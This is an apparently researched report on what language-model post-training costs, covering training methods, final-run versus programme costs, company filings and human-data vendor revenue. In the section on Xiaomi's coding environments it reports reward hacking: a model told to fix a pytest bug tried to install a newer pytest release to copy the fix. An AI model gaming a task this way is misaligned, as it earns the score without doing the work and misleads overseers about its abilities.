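# Where the money goes in post-training and what that means for safety work

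## What happens in post-training and what has to be paid for

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they feed a neural network enormous amounts of text, often with images and sound, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it is good at predicting what comes next. This produces a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but tends to continue a text rather than answer a question. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that uses tools to carry out tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive, and adds that synthetic data, which is generated by algorithms instead of people, is reducing the labour.

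Post-training uses the same tools to improve a model's capability and its alignment. Capability is what the model can do, such as fix a bug or solve an equation. Alignment is whether the model behaves as its developers and users intend, including what it declines to do. Spending on one often improves the other, so the cost is hard to divide between them.

### Demonstrations and preferences

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with good answers, called demonstrations, and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). People wrote most of the early demonstrations. Now a stronger model usually writes them, a practice known as distillation. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert judges that such answers are better than what most human writers can produce at scale, except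 on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Datasets have grown accordingly, from roughly 10 million tokens in Alpaca (2023), which has 52,000 examples, to roughly 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 (2025). SFT serves both purposes, since a demonstration can show how to prove a theorem or how to turn down a dangerous request.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the fact that people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. It runs in four steps:

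1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person marks which answer is better. This is a preference label.
3. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give the better answer a higher score.
4. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

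The usual loss for the third step is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Minimising the loss makes the gap between two scores reflect the odds that a person would pick the first answer. The reward model therefore learns from people's choices, but it can score far more answers than anyone will ever read. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown. RLHF mainly serves alignment in the everyday sense of helpfulness, tone, and avoiding behaviour that the developer dislikes.

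Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the person with a model at the second step of RLHF. The method began with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed for its Claude models. In the first half of Constitutional AI, a model answers a prompt, then repeatedly criticises its answer against a written principle and revises it. The developer fine-tunes on the final versions. In the second half, a feedback model reads a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and picks the better answer. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, and the remaining steps are the same as in RLHF. People still write the principles that the models apply. The original aim was harmlessness, so RLAIF also began as alignment work, but developers now use AI feedback for nearly everything.

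### Verifiers, rubrics and environments

Much of the recent growth in post-training has come from reinforcement learning without preference labels. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. The developer draws a batch of tasks, and the current model makes several attempts at each, a step called sampling or rollout. The attempts are scored, the trainer computes a gradient update (the change to the weights), and the updated model attempts the next batch. SFT works through a fixed set of examples, but in this loop every update makes the old samples out of date, so the developer has to pay for new ones.

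A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows what the samples are for. It compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (score of this attempt − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them even though the group's whole sampling budget has been spent.

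In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a verifier, a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs tests on code. The signal then comes from whoever wrote the solution or the tests. This kind of training is mostly used to improve capabilities. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check, while reward models apply broadly but need preference labels and can be opaque.

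Rubrics extend the method to tasks without a checkable answer. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. If the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the criteria might be that there are exactly five, that each comes from a different culture, and that the prose is clear. A judge model marks each criterion, and the trainer combines the marks into one score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Rubrics can serve either purpose, because a criterion can reward a correct diagnosis or an honest statement of doubt.

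Agents need an environment with files, software, a starting state, and a way to score the end state, not just a prompt and a checker. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) shows how much work goes into building one. The technical report covers two models that the company trained with a short SFT stage and then large-scale reinforcement learning. For coding tasks, the team drew on public code repositories, requests from its own employees, and licensed data vendors. The tests that define success had to fail before the reference fix and pass after it, eight times in a row. A coding agent then attempted each task four times, and a second agent read all four attempts to look for tests that were too lax or too strict.

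Even so, models found shortcuts. When given a bug to fix in pytest, a popular testing tool, the model tried to install a newer release of pytest and read the fix there. This is reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task. Xiaomi had another agent search its environments for such leaks and kept removing them until that agent found none.

Closing those leaks makes the coding score more accurate, so it counts as capability work. It also stops training from rewarding a kind of cheating, which is an alignment concern. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 for helpfulness and safety in the same reinforcement learning runs that raised its capability. Runs like these have no separate alignment cost, so anyone who wants a figure for alignment spending has to choose a rule for splitting the shared costs.

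### The bill

The whole bill is a sum of seven items:

**total = sampling + labels + gradient updates + building tasks and environments + evaluation + staff + failed experiments**

Evaluation covers benchmarks, which track progress, and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking the model to look for dangerous behaviour before release. Failed experiments are the runs and datasets that never reach a product. The total is correct only if each dollar is counted once, and the categories make double counting easy. For example, the salary of an engineer who writes environments could be counted under staff or under tasks.

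AI labels are hard to classify because they serve the same purpose as human labels but are paid for as compute. In the reinforcement learning run for Xiaomi's larger model, grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost, all of it compute. If a company moves its judging from people to models, its label budget will fall and its compute budget will rise, even if the amount of judging grows.

How often a cost recurs matters as much as its size. A developer pays once per prompt to create the prompt and any demonstration, reference answer, rubric, set of tests or environment that goes with it. The developer pays again on every pass over the prompts for sampling, scoring, the gradient update, and copying the new weights to the machines that generate samples. If F is the one-time cost, v is the cost of each pass and N is the number of passes, the total cost is F + N × v.

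Preference labels fall between the two. Each label compares two answers, and it helps most when those answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. As the model changes, old comparisons become less useful and the developer buys new ones. According to Lambert, Meta collected the preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Written demonstrations do not become outdated in this way, because they train the base model directly.

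### An invented example

This example uses a training set of 10,000 prompts, with 8 samples per prompt and 4,000 tokens per sample. Every quantity and price in the table is invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Item | Calculation | Cost | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 320 million tokens at $1 per million | $320 | every pass |
| AI judge | 80,000 samples × 5,000 tokens read, at $0.50 per million | $200 | every pass |
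| Human label, quick | 10,000 prompts × $5 | $50,000 | once, if the label can be reused |
| Human label, expert | 10,000 prompts × $100 | $1 million | once, if the label can be reused |

One pass of sampling over the prompts costs less than a hundredth of the cheapest human labelling. It would take about 156 passes to cost as much as the $50,000 set of labels, and 3,125 to cost as much as the expert labels. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that training usually covers each prompt only once or twice.

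The comparison is fragile, though, because it assumes that labels can be reused on every pass, as reference answers can. If people had to judge fresh outputs each time, labeling costs would recur too, and total spending on sampling would never match them. The comparison also assumes one label per prompt; with one per sample, the $5 labels would cost $400,000. And it leaves out gradient updates, which cost Xiaomi almost exactly as much as sampling did. At that ratio, including them would halve the 156 passes to 78, though the ratio varies widely with the workload.

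Sample length matters most. A 4,000-token answer is one or several pages of reasoning, whereas Xiaomi's agents made 16 attempts per task, at roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. With those figures in the example, still at $1 per million tokens, one pass costs between $17,600 and $24,000, so by the third pass sampling has cost more than the $50,000 spent on labels. This overstates the sampling cost somewhat, since part of each attempt is tool output, which the model reads and does not write. The labels would cost more too, because nobody would check a transcript of that length for $5. Labels therefore cost far more than computing for short answers and quick ratings, but the comparison needs to be recalculated for agents.

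### Marginal, final-run and programme cost

The word "cost" has three meanings in arguments about post-training, and the figures differ by orders of magnitude.

Marginal cost is the price of one more unit, such as a label, a sample or a pass. The invented table lists only marginal costs. Real comparisons of human and AI labels are usually marginal too, such as Lambert's estimate that a human preference label costs $1 to more than $10 and an AI one less than a cent. A marginal cost reveals little without the marginal return, which developers seldom publish. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which SFT produced a strong result and reinforcement learning then added only a little. The paper suggests that this pattern is common and under-reported, because most accounts give only the gain from the whole pipeline.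 One experiment cannot establish how common the pattern is, but the complaint about reporting is fair.

The cost of the final run is what the developer spent on the run that produced the released model. Xiaomi disclosed spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. It divided the larger model's spending among sampling, gradient updates and grading, and these shares add up to 100%. The $2.6 million therefore excludes building the tasks, repeated searches for leaks, vendors' licences, the early experiments that first exposed the reward hacking, and salaries.

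Programme cost includes all of that. Microsoft AI says that to develop its model it built data pipelines, training infrastructure, environments and rewards, evaluation suites and safety tests, most of which have to exist before a final run can start. Lambert says a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000, with the data arriving over about six weeks and much of the early material unusable. Lambert also thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never reaches a final model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is also a programme cost, but it includes pretraining, so it does not show what post-training alone costs.

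People who disagree about whether post-training is cheap are often each right about a different cost. An AI label can cost less than a hundredth as much as a human one, while a final run costs a few million dollars and the programme behind it costs many times that. Which of these costs a safety project incurs also determines who can do it. A university group that tests one reward change on a released model pays close to the marginal cost, though it also has to do the setup work. A group that wants to know whether the same change would survive in a frontier developer's full pipeline needs that pipeline, so it has to pay the programme cost.

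## What company accounts show about research spending

Company accounts are the best public evidence on programme cost because they cover failed experiments and abandoned models as well as successful runs. But the figures are broad totals, and no published breakdown isolates post-training. Outsiders have to estimate even the cost of the final runs.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, made such an estimate for the 2024 spending of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. Their prospectuses disclosed their spending on R&D compute, which includes all computing used to develop models but excludes computing used to serve customers. Denain and Wu (2026) compared the three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

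| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The last column is the share multiplied by the total. A final run here includes both pretraining and post-training, so 9.6% is not the share OpenAI spent on post-training. It includes the reinforcement learning that produced a released model, but excludes post-training spending on trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. Nobody has published how much post-training spending falls inside or outside that share.

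### From operations to dollars

For the two Chinese companies, the total comes from the prospectus and the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu built it in five steps:

1. Take the number of arithmetic operations that went into training each released model, mostly from Epoch AI's database. Where a developer has published too little, use a range.
2. Divide by the number of operations that one chip really performs in an hour. This is its peak speed per second × utilisation × 3,600, where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the workload achieves.
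3. Multiply the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.
4. Repeat the calculation 50,000 times, drawing a new utilisation, price and (where uncertain) operation count each time. The spread of the answers gives the error range.
5. Add up the models and divide by the company's R&D compute spending, with the spending period starting one quarter before the release period, since companies pay for a model before they release it.

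Suppose a model took 10²⁴ operations to train on Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilisation, the run needs about 1.1 million chip-hours, or $2.2 million at $2 an hour. The cost would be $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $5.6 million at 15% and $3. Each of the 50,000 draws applies one utilisation and one price to every model, because Denain and Wu treat these as conditions of the market and the period. A wrong guess therefore shifts the cost estimates for all the models in the same direction, so the errors don't average out.

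The article assumes lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, since the chips spend much of their time generating samples. It gives the range as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. At $2 an hour, 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning cost $2.8 million to $11 million with the first range and $5.6 million to $56 million with the second. The discrepancy affects only the post-training estimates.

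Epoch AI used a cruder method for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period. It multiplied a guessed number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by a guessed duration (90 to 165 days) and the same rental prices, which gives a range of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, the o-series, it assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the computing used for the base model. Those models owed their abilities largely to reinforcement learning, so the estimate is vaguest about post-training, the subject of this report.

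The $5 billion total also rests partly on an assumption. According to press reports, documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research figure spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of actual research spending. Assuming three years would raise the total to $6 billion and lower the final-run share to 8%. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year.

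### A video model and other weak points

MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They find this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models. That may be true, but revenue is weak evidence of what a single run cost. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. If MiniMax's remaining models cost about $17 million, a $51 million Hailuo run would raise the share to 48%.

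The R&D compute totals are also uncertain. The Z.ai prospectus does not separately report spending on the hardware Z.ai owns and uses for R&D, so the true total is higher and the final run's share of it lower. The totals are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company expenses. That breakdown lists $142 million of R&D compute for MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for those three quarters plus the one before. For Z.ai, it lists $183 million in the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of Denain and Wu's total for the previous half-year. Z.ai's spending may have jumped more than fivefold, or the two analyses may count different things. If the totals in the table above are too low, they overstate the final run's share.

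Shares of spending also differ from shares of computing. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs, OpenAI's final runs, at 9.6% of the dollars, would be about 17.5% of the operations.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, but the estimates strongly support the word "minority" in the title. Even the highest GPT-4.5 figure is less than a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute, and MiniMax's share is just under half with the most expensive Hailuo run in the range.

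### OpenAI's audited accounts

In June 2026 the writer Ed Zitron published figures from audited OpenAI accounts that had not been made public. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, lists four lines of cost:

| Cost, in billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
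| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total | 12.48 | about 34 |

The Financial Times reported the same 2025 totals, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Research and development made up 56% of costs in 2025. That category is broader than R&D compute, since companies normally include researchers' salaries and purchased services in it. Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for R&D compute in 2024 is 64% of that year's $7.81 billion in R&D spending, which is plausible. OpenAI's final runs that year cost about 6% of all R&D spending, compared with 9.6% of R&D compute.

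OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud provider, $10.59 billion in 2025 for research and development, and Zitron thinks this was most likely the cost of training. The other $8.6 billion of OpenAI's research spending must have covered researchers' pay, any computing from other suppliers, and whatever the company spent on human labels and purchased environments. That total is too high to be a useful upper limit on spending for human data.

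### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) warns that the information is incomplete and may change. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion and the operating loss was $693 million, so operating costs were about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up slightly more than half of those costs.

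*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that most of the $8.945 billion spent on compute went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. By that estimate, R&D compute cost more than $4.5 billion over six months, or about $6 billion if research used everything that customers did not.

The research expense includes nearly all of Anthropic's computing because the company has mostly rented it. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, was surprised to find only $482 million of capital spending in the half-year. A developer that buys its own chips records them as capital spending and spreads the cost over several years, so its research expense in any one year can look small next to Anthropic's. Tully also describes what Anthropic calls compute efficiency, revenue divided by the cost of compute, which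 reached 2.08 in the second quarter. As the investment research firm Sacra points out, this ratio is not a profit margin on Claude, because the cost of compute includes research.

Epoch AI had earlier used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to R&D and $2.7 billion to serving customers. The filing shows $4.381 billion for the first nine months of that year, so the estimate implies about $2.4 billion for the last quarter. Anthropic spent roughly $2 billion in the third quarter, so the press reports look about right.

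### How fast the totals grow

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's computing bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. That implies just under $17 billion for 2025, close to the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for all purposes that year.

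Spending figures somewhat overstate the growth in computing, because paying more per chip-hour raises spending without adding any research. Anthropic's compute efficiency fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, which the company blamed mainly on $5 billion of short-term capacity rented at higher prices.

Much of Anthropic's future infrastructure spending is already fixed. Tully counts $630 billion in seven infrastructure contracts, and 70% of that amount cannot be cancelled. When a company must pay for chips whether or not it uses them, running another post-training experiment mainly means giving up other uses of those chips, such as serving customers. The accounts don't show the value of those other uses.

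Growth at this rate also makes old percentages risky to reuse. OpenAI's 9.6% comes from a year when it spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, and reinforcement learning has expanded a great deal since. Multiplying 9.6% by a 2026 budget would give a precise-looking but unsupported number.

### The missing lines

None of the reported figures lists post-training, human data or safety separately. In OpenAI's four lines, all three fall somewhere within research and development, or partly within other lines. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI could separate R&D compute, computing for customers, and staff, which left $86 million and $48 million respectively. That remainder probably includes payments to outside labelling firms, along with marketing and everything else. For Anthropic, the reported figures show only the split between research and customers. The prospectus is more than 400 pages long, so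 the coverage could have missed a note on one of these items, but no reported figure comes from such a note.

To work out the cost of post-training, a reader would need separate figures for labels, staff and the other items, as well as how computing was split between post-training and pretraining.

Because of the gaps, the accounts also don't show any switch from human labels to AI labels. Payments to labelling firms and computing for judge models can both fall under research and development. If OpenAI had replaced half of its human labelling with model judges in 2025, the four lines would look much the same, apart from any saving in the total. Accounts with this little detail can't show whether cheap AI labels are crowding out careful human oversight, and what data vendors sell is better evidence.

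The only public figure for safety comes from outside the accounts. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers a single week, leaves out salaries and labels, and depends on what the company chose to count as safety. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such metrics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's prospectus closely and thought it played down Anthropic's willingness to make real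 sacrifices for safety. Companies write prospectuses to sell shares, so the tone is poor evidence of how much Anthropic spends on safety.

Companies could keep better records. To help verify a slowdown in AI development, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log every workload with its chip-hours, type, model and data, then publish totals for capabilities research and other uses. The published totals would not show post-training separately. The log itself could, because one sample entry identifies the reinforcement learning environments that a job used, but it would not include money paid to people.

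### What a copied run leaves out

If final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute, then each dollar spent on them came with about $9.40 of other research computing. For Z.ai the figure is about $7.10, and for MiniMax $3.40. Someone who repeats a finished run pays for that run but can skip much of the other spending, because the original developer has already found out which ideas fail. However, some of the other spending produced synthetic data that the copier also needs, and some went to research for later models.

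Denain and Wu predict that companies behind the frontier will need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their computing into final runs. These companies can learn from publications and rumours, train on a leading model's outputs, or simply find out that something is possible. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Z.ai does not clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and it is even weaker if Hailuo is excluded, because MiniMax's share then drops to about Z.ai's level.

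The argument that copying is cheap doesn't depend on that pattern. It requires only a published recipe that works, but it is weaker when someone wants to change the recipe. A safety researcher who repeats a published reinforcement learning run gets the settings that worked, but usually no record of those that failed. If the researcher then replaces the reward with one that penalises deception, the old settings may no longer be suitable, and the researcher has to pay for experiments that the original developer never ran to find better ones.

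## How much laboratories pay for human data

AI developers do not publish what they pay people for training data, but revenue figures exist for the vendors that sell it to them, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. These vendors recruit workers, from casual raters to doctors and lawyers, and sell the comparisons, worked answers, rubrics and tasks they produce. Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, based on the vendors' revenue, that developers now spend more on people than on computing. If so, developers have a strong financial reason to replace human labels with AI ones.

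### A ratio of 3.1

Zhu and Kang compared the major labelling companies' total estimated revenue for 2024 with the total publicly reported compute costs of leading models released that year, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 2. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the compute costs. They also cite two published runs, MiniMax-M1 and SkyRL-SQL, but for these they assume a price of $100 per label.

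Zhu and Kang call their compute figure a marginal cost. In the terms used earlier, it is the cost of final runs, because it excludes the research that comes before training and the construction of data centres. They state these exclusions openly, but the exclusions largely determine the result. They put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at about $870 million. If Scale had been the only vendor, a ratio of 3.1 between data and compute spending would imply that training all the models together cost about $280 million. Including the other vendors raises that figure, but it stays far below what developers spent on research. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute alone at about $5 billion. Scale's sales to all its customers were about 17% of that amount, and vendors would have needed sales of $15.5 billion to reach 3.1 times it.

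The numerator is too broad for the denominator. It includes everything the vendors sold in a year, to any customer and for any purpose. Some of that data went into models that were released later or not at all, and some went into evaluation. Zhu and Kang name no Google models, yet Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that all the leading laboratories were spending considerable amounts with Scale. A developer can also use the same data for several models.

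Other errors push the ratio the opposite way. Vendor revenue excludes people whom developers employ directly, such as the tutors xAI has hired from the start. Kourabi and Patel also put Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, at least 60% more than the figure Zhu and Kang quote. The total should include vendors' profit margins if it measures what developers pay for data, but not if it measures what workers are paid. The ratio is therefore a rough comparison of two markets. It doesn't measure the share of a training budget spent on labels, which is what Zhu and Kang set out to assess.

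Their growth figure is much less reliable. They report that data labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. The vendors' combined sales cannot have grown that fast, because a market worth, say, $1.5 billion in 2024 would have been worth $17 million in 2023, when Scale was already seven years old.

Zhu and Kang explain that most of the growth factor comes from Mercor, a company that started in 2023 and reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annualised revenue faster than any company before it. They give no formula, but averaging the vendors' growth factors would let one company dominate the result in this way. If three vendors each doubled their sales from $200 million to $400 million and a fourth went from $1 million to $100 million, their combined sales would grow 2.2-fold. The average of their four growth factors would be 26.5, almost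 entirely because of the fourth vendor, which would have 8% of the market.

Mercor's $100 million was also a run rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. SiliconANGLE (2025) dates that figure to March 2025, so Mercor's revenue in 2024 was presumably much lower. Zhu and Kang do not expect such growth to continue.

### The vendors since then

Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. (A Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, gives the 70% as year-on-year growth, which understates how fast Mercor grew.) About 91% of the half-year revenue, or $559 million, came from makers of foundation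 models. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Gross revenue here means everything that customers pay, including the part Mercor passes on to its workers. TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* includes the defence that audit firms recommend this practice and that Surge and Scale follow it too. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子's summary and a later one by 周 (2026), *揭秘Mercor*. That comes to roughly $410 million for the first half of 2026.

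Contractors' share of each dollar of sales is likely to shrink. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and 茄子 reports that the company expects 46% next year and 56% in 2030. If contractors receive the rest of the revenue, their share will fall from 73 cents in 2025 to 44 cents in 2030. Mercor's sales could then grow by two thirds without any increase in contractors' total pay.

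Run rates also make Mercor look bigger than its sales so far. In July 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reported Mercor's statement that it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue. That is about $167 million a month, but the company averaged $102 million a month in the first half of the year. Both figures can be correct for a company that is growing quickly, but only the lower one measures what customers had already paid.

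Mercor's revenue will also become a worse guide to what laboratories spend, because the company forecasts that foundation model companies will supply less than a third of it by 2030. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion and described a push to sell the same services to large companies outside AI.

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, and several other laboratories stopped buying data from Scale. Kourabi and Patel explain that these laboratories did not want Meta to learn which data they were requesting. Scale told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, about half of the $2 billion forecast that Zhu and Kang quote as evidence of soaring demand. Scale now builds AI applications for large companies and government agencies, so even that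 figure includes substantial revenue from work other than training data. Some of Mercor's growth probably came from business that Scale lost.

The figures for Surge's revenue conflict. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, gives $1.4 billion for 2025, while Kourabi and Patel thought in January 2026 that its run rate was closer to $1 billion.

Using the higher figure for Surge, these three vendors had combined sales of about $2.8 billion in 2025. *Feeding the machine* reports a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders of over $10 billion for the whole market that year, with the vast majority coming from about five companies. It adds that no good statistics exist. The AI researcher Will DePue, in *A Stargate for Data*, puts current spending across all vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding the laboratories' internal work. If the $10 billion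 is right, more than $7 billion must have gone to other vendors, the owners of licensed data, or the developers' own staff. The insiders may also have guessed too high.

Chinese laboratories buy from the same vendors. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. The figure is second-hand, from two entrepreneurs who told Forbes that they had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door* reports that Mercor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories, and that a smaller vendor, AfterQuery, has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from China. Mercor's Chinese sales that quarter were therefore below $12 million, so most of the $500 million, if that figure is accurate,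 goes to its competitors. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese developers as clients, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

An even split of the $500 million would be about $83 million per laboratory, more than half of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the year to September 2025. The big internet groups probably pay far more than the smaller developers, but the comparison still suggests that human data takes a larger share of the budget at companies with less compute.

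### Environments

Part of this money buys reinforcement learning (RL) environments, for which prices are easier to find than budgets. Kourabi and Patel report that vendors hire overseas developers to copy websites such as DoorDash, often for about $20,000 per site, and that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to develop its ChatGPT agent. At that price, 300 copies would have cost $6 million. A detailed replica of an office messaging program like Slack costs around $300,000, according to an Epoch AI figure in Lawfare.

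Lawfare also reports that laboratories spend billions of dollars a year on environments. Website copies can't account for much of that, since $1 billion would buy 50,000 of them, or about 3,300 of the Slack-style workplaces. More of the money probably goes on the tasks inside the environments. Doctors, lawyers and bankers describe the work, write the expected solutions and decide how to score the results. For instance, Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to post-train a Qwen model, and Mercor reports that the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%.

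The billions for environments overlap with data vendors' revenue, so adding the two would count many of the same dollars twice. Mercor, for example, sells environments itself, and in July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs them.

Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, which helps keep prices down. They believe OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, and they report that it is building its own human data team. Once that team takes over work from vendors, OpenAI will no longer pay their margins, and vendor revenue will fall even if OpenAI pays as many people as before. That drop would wrongly suggest to outsiders that AI labels were replacing people.

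### Greenblatt's reply

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh argues that AI has improved mainly because developers keep adding more and better data, with at least hundreds of experts writing examples and rubrics for each skill. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that spending on these experts explains much of the progress. Greenblatt estimates that progress would be less than 25% slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on people who label or write individual data points.

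Greenblatt believes that direct spending on data is not very high compared with spending on researchers and especially on computing for experiments, and that it is not growing very fast. The evidence on growth is mixed. Scale's revenue rose by only about 15% in 2025, but Mercor's half-year sales were 3.4 times its 2025 half-year average.

Greenblatt also separates buying data from working out how to make it. The example is FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text that improved pretraining. Designing a better filter requires almost no understanding of any single document, so Greenblatt counts the work as R&D. By this definition, much of what people loosely call progress from data is R&D. The distinction matters for Dwarkesh's account, which counts the successful attempts from reinforcement learning as data, because such data can drive progress while very little money goes to human experts.

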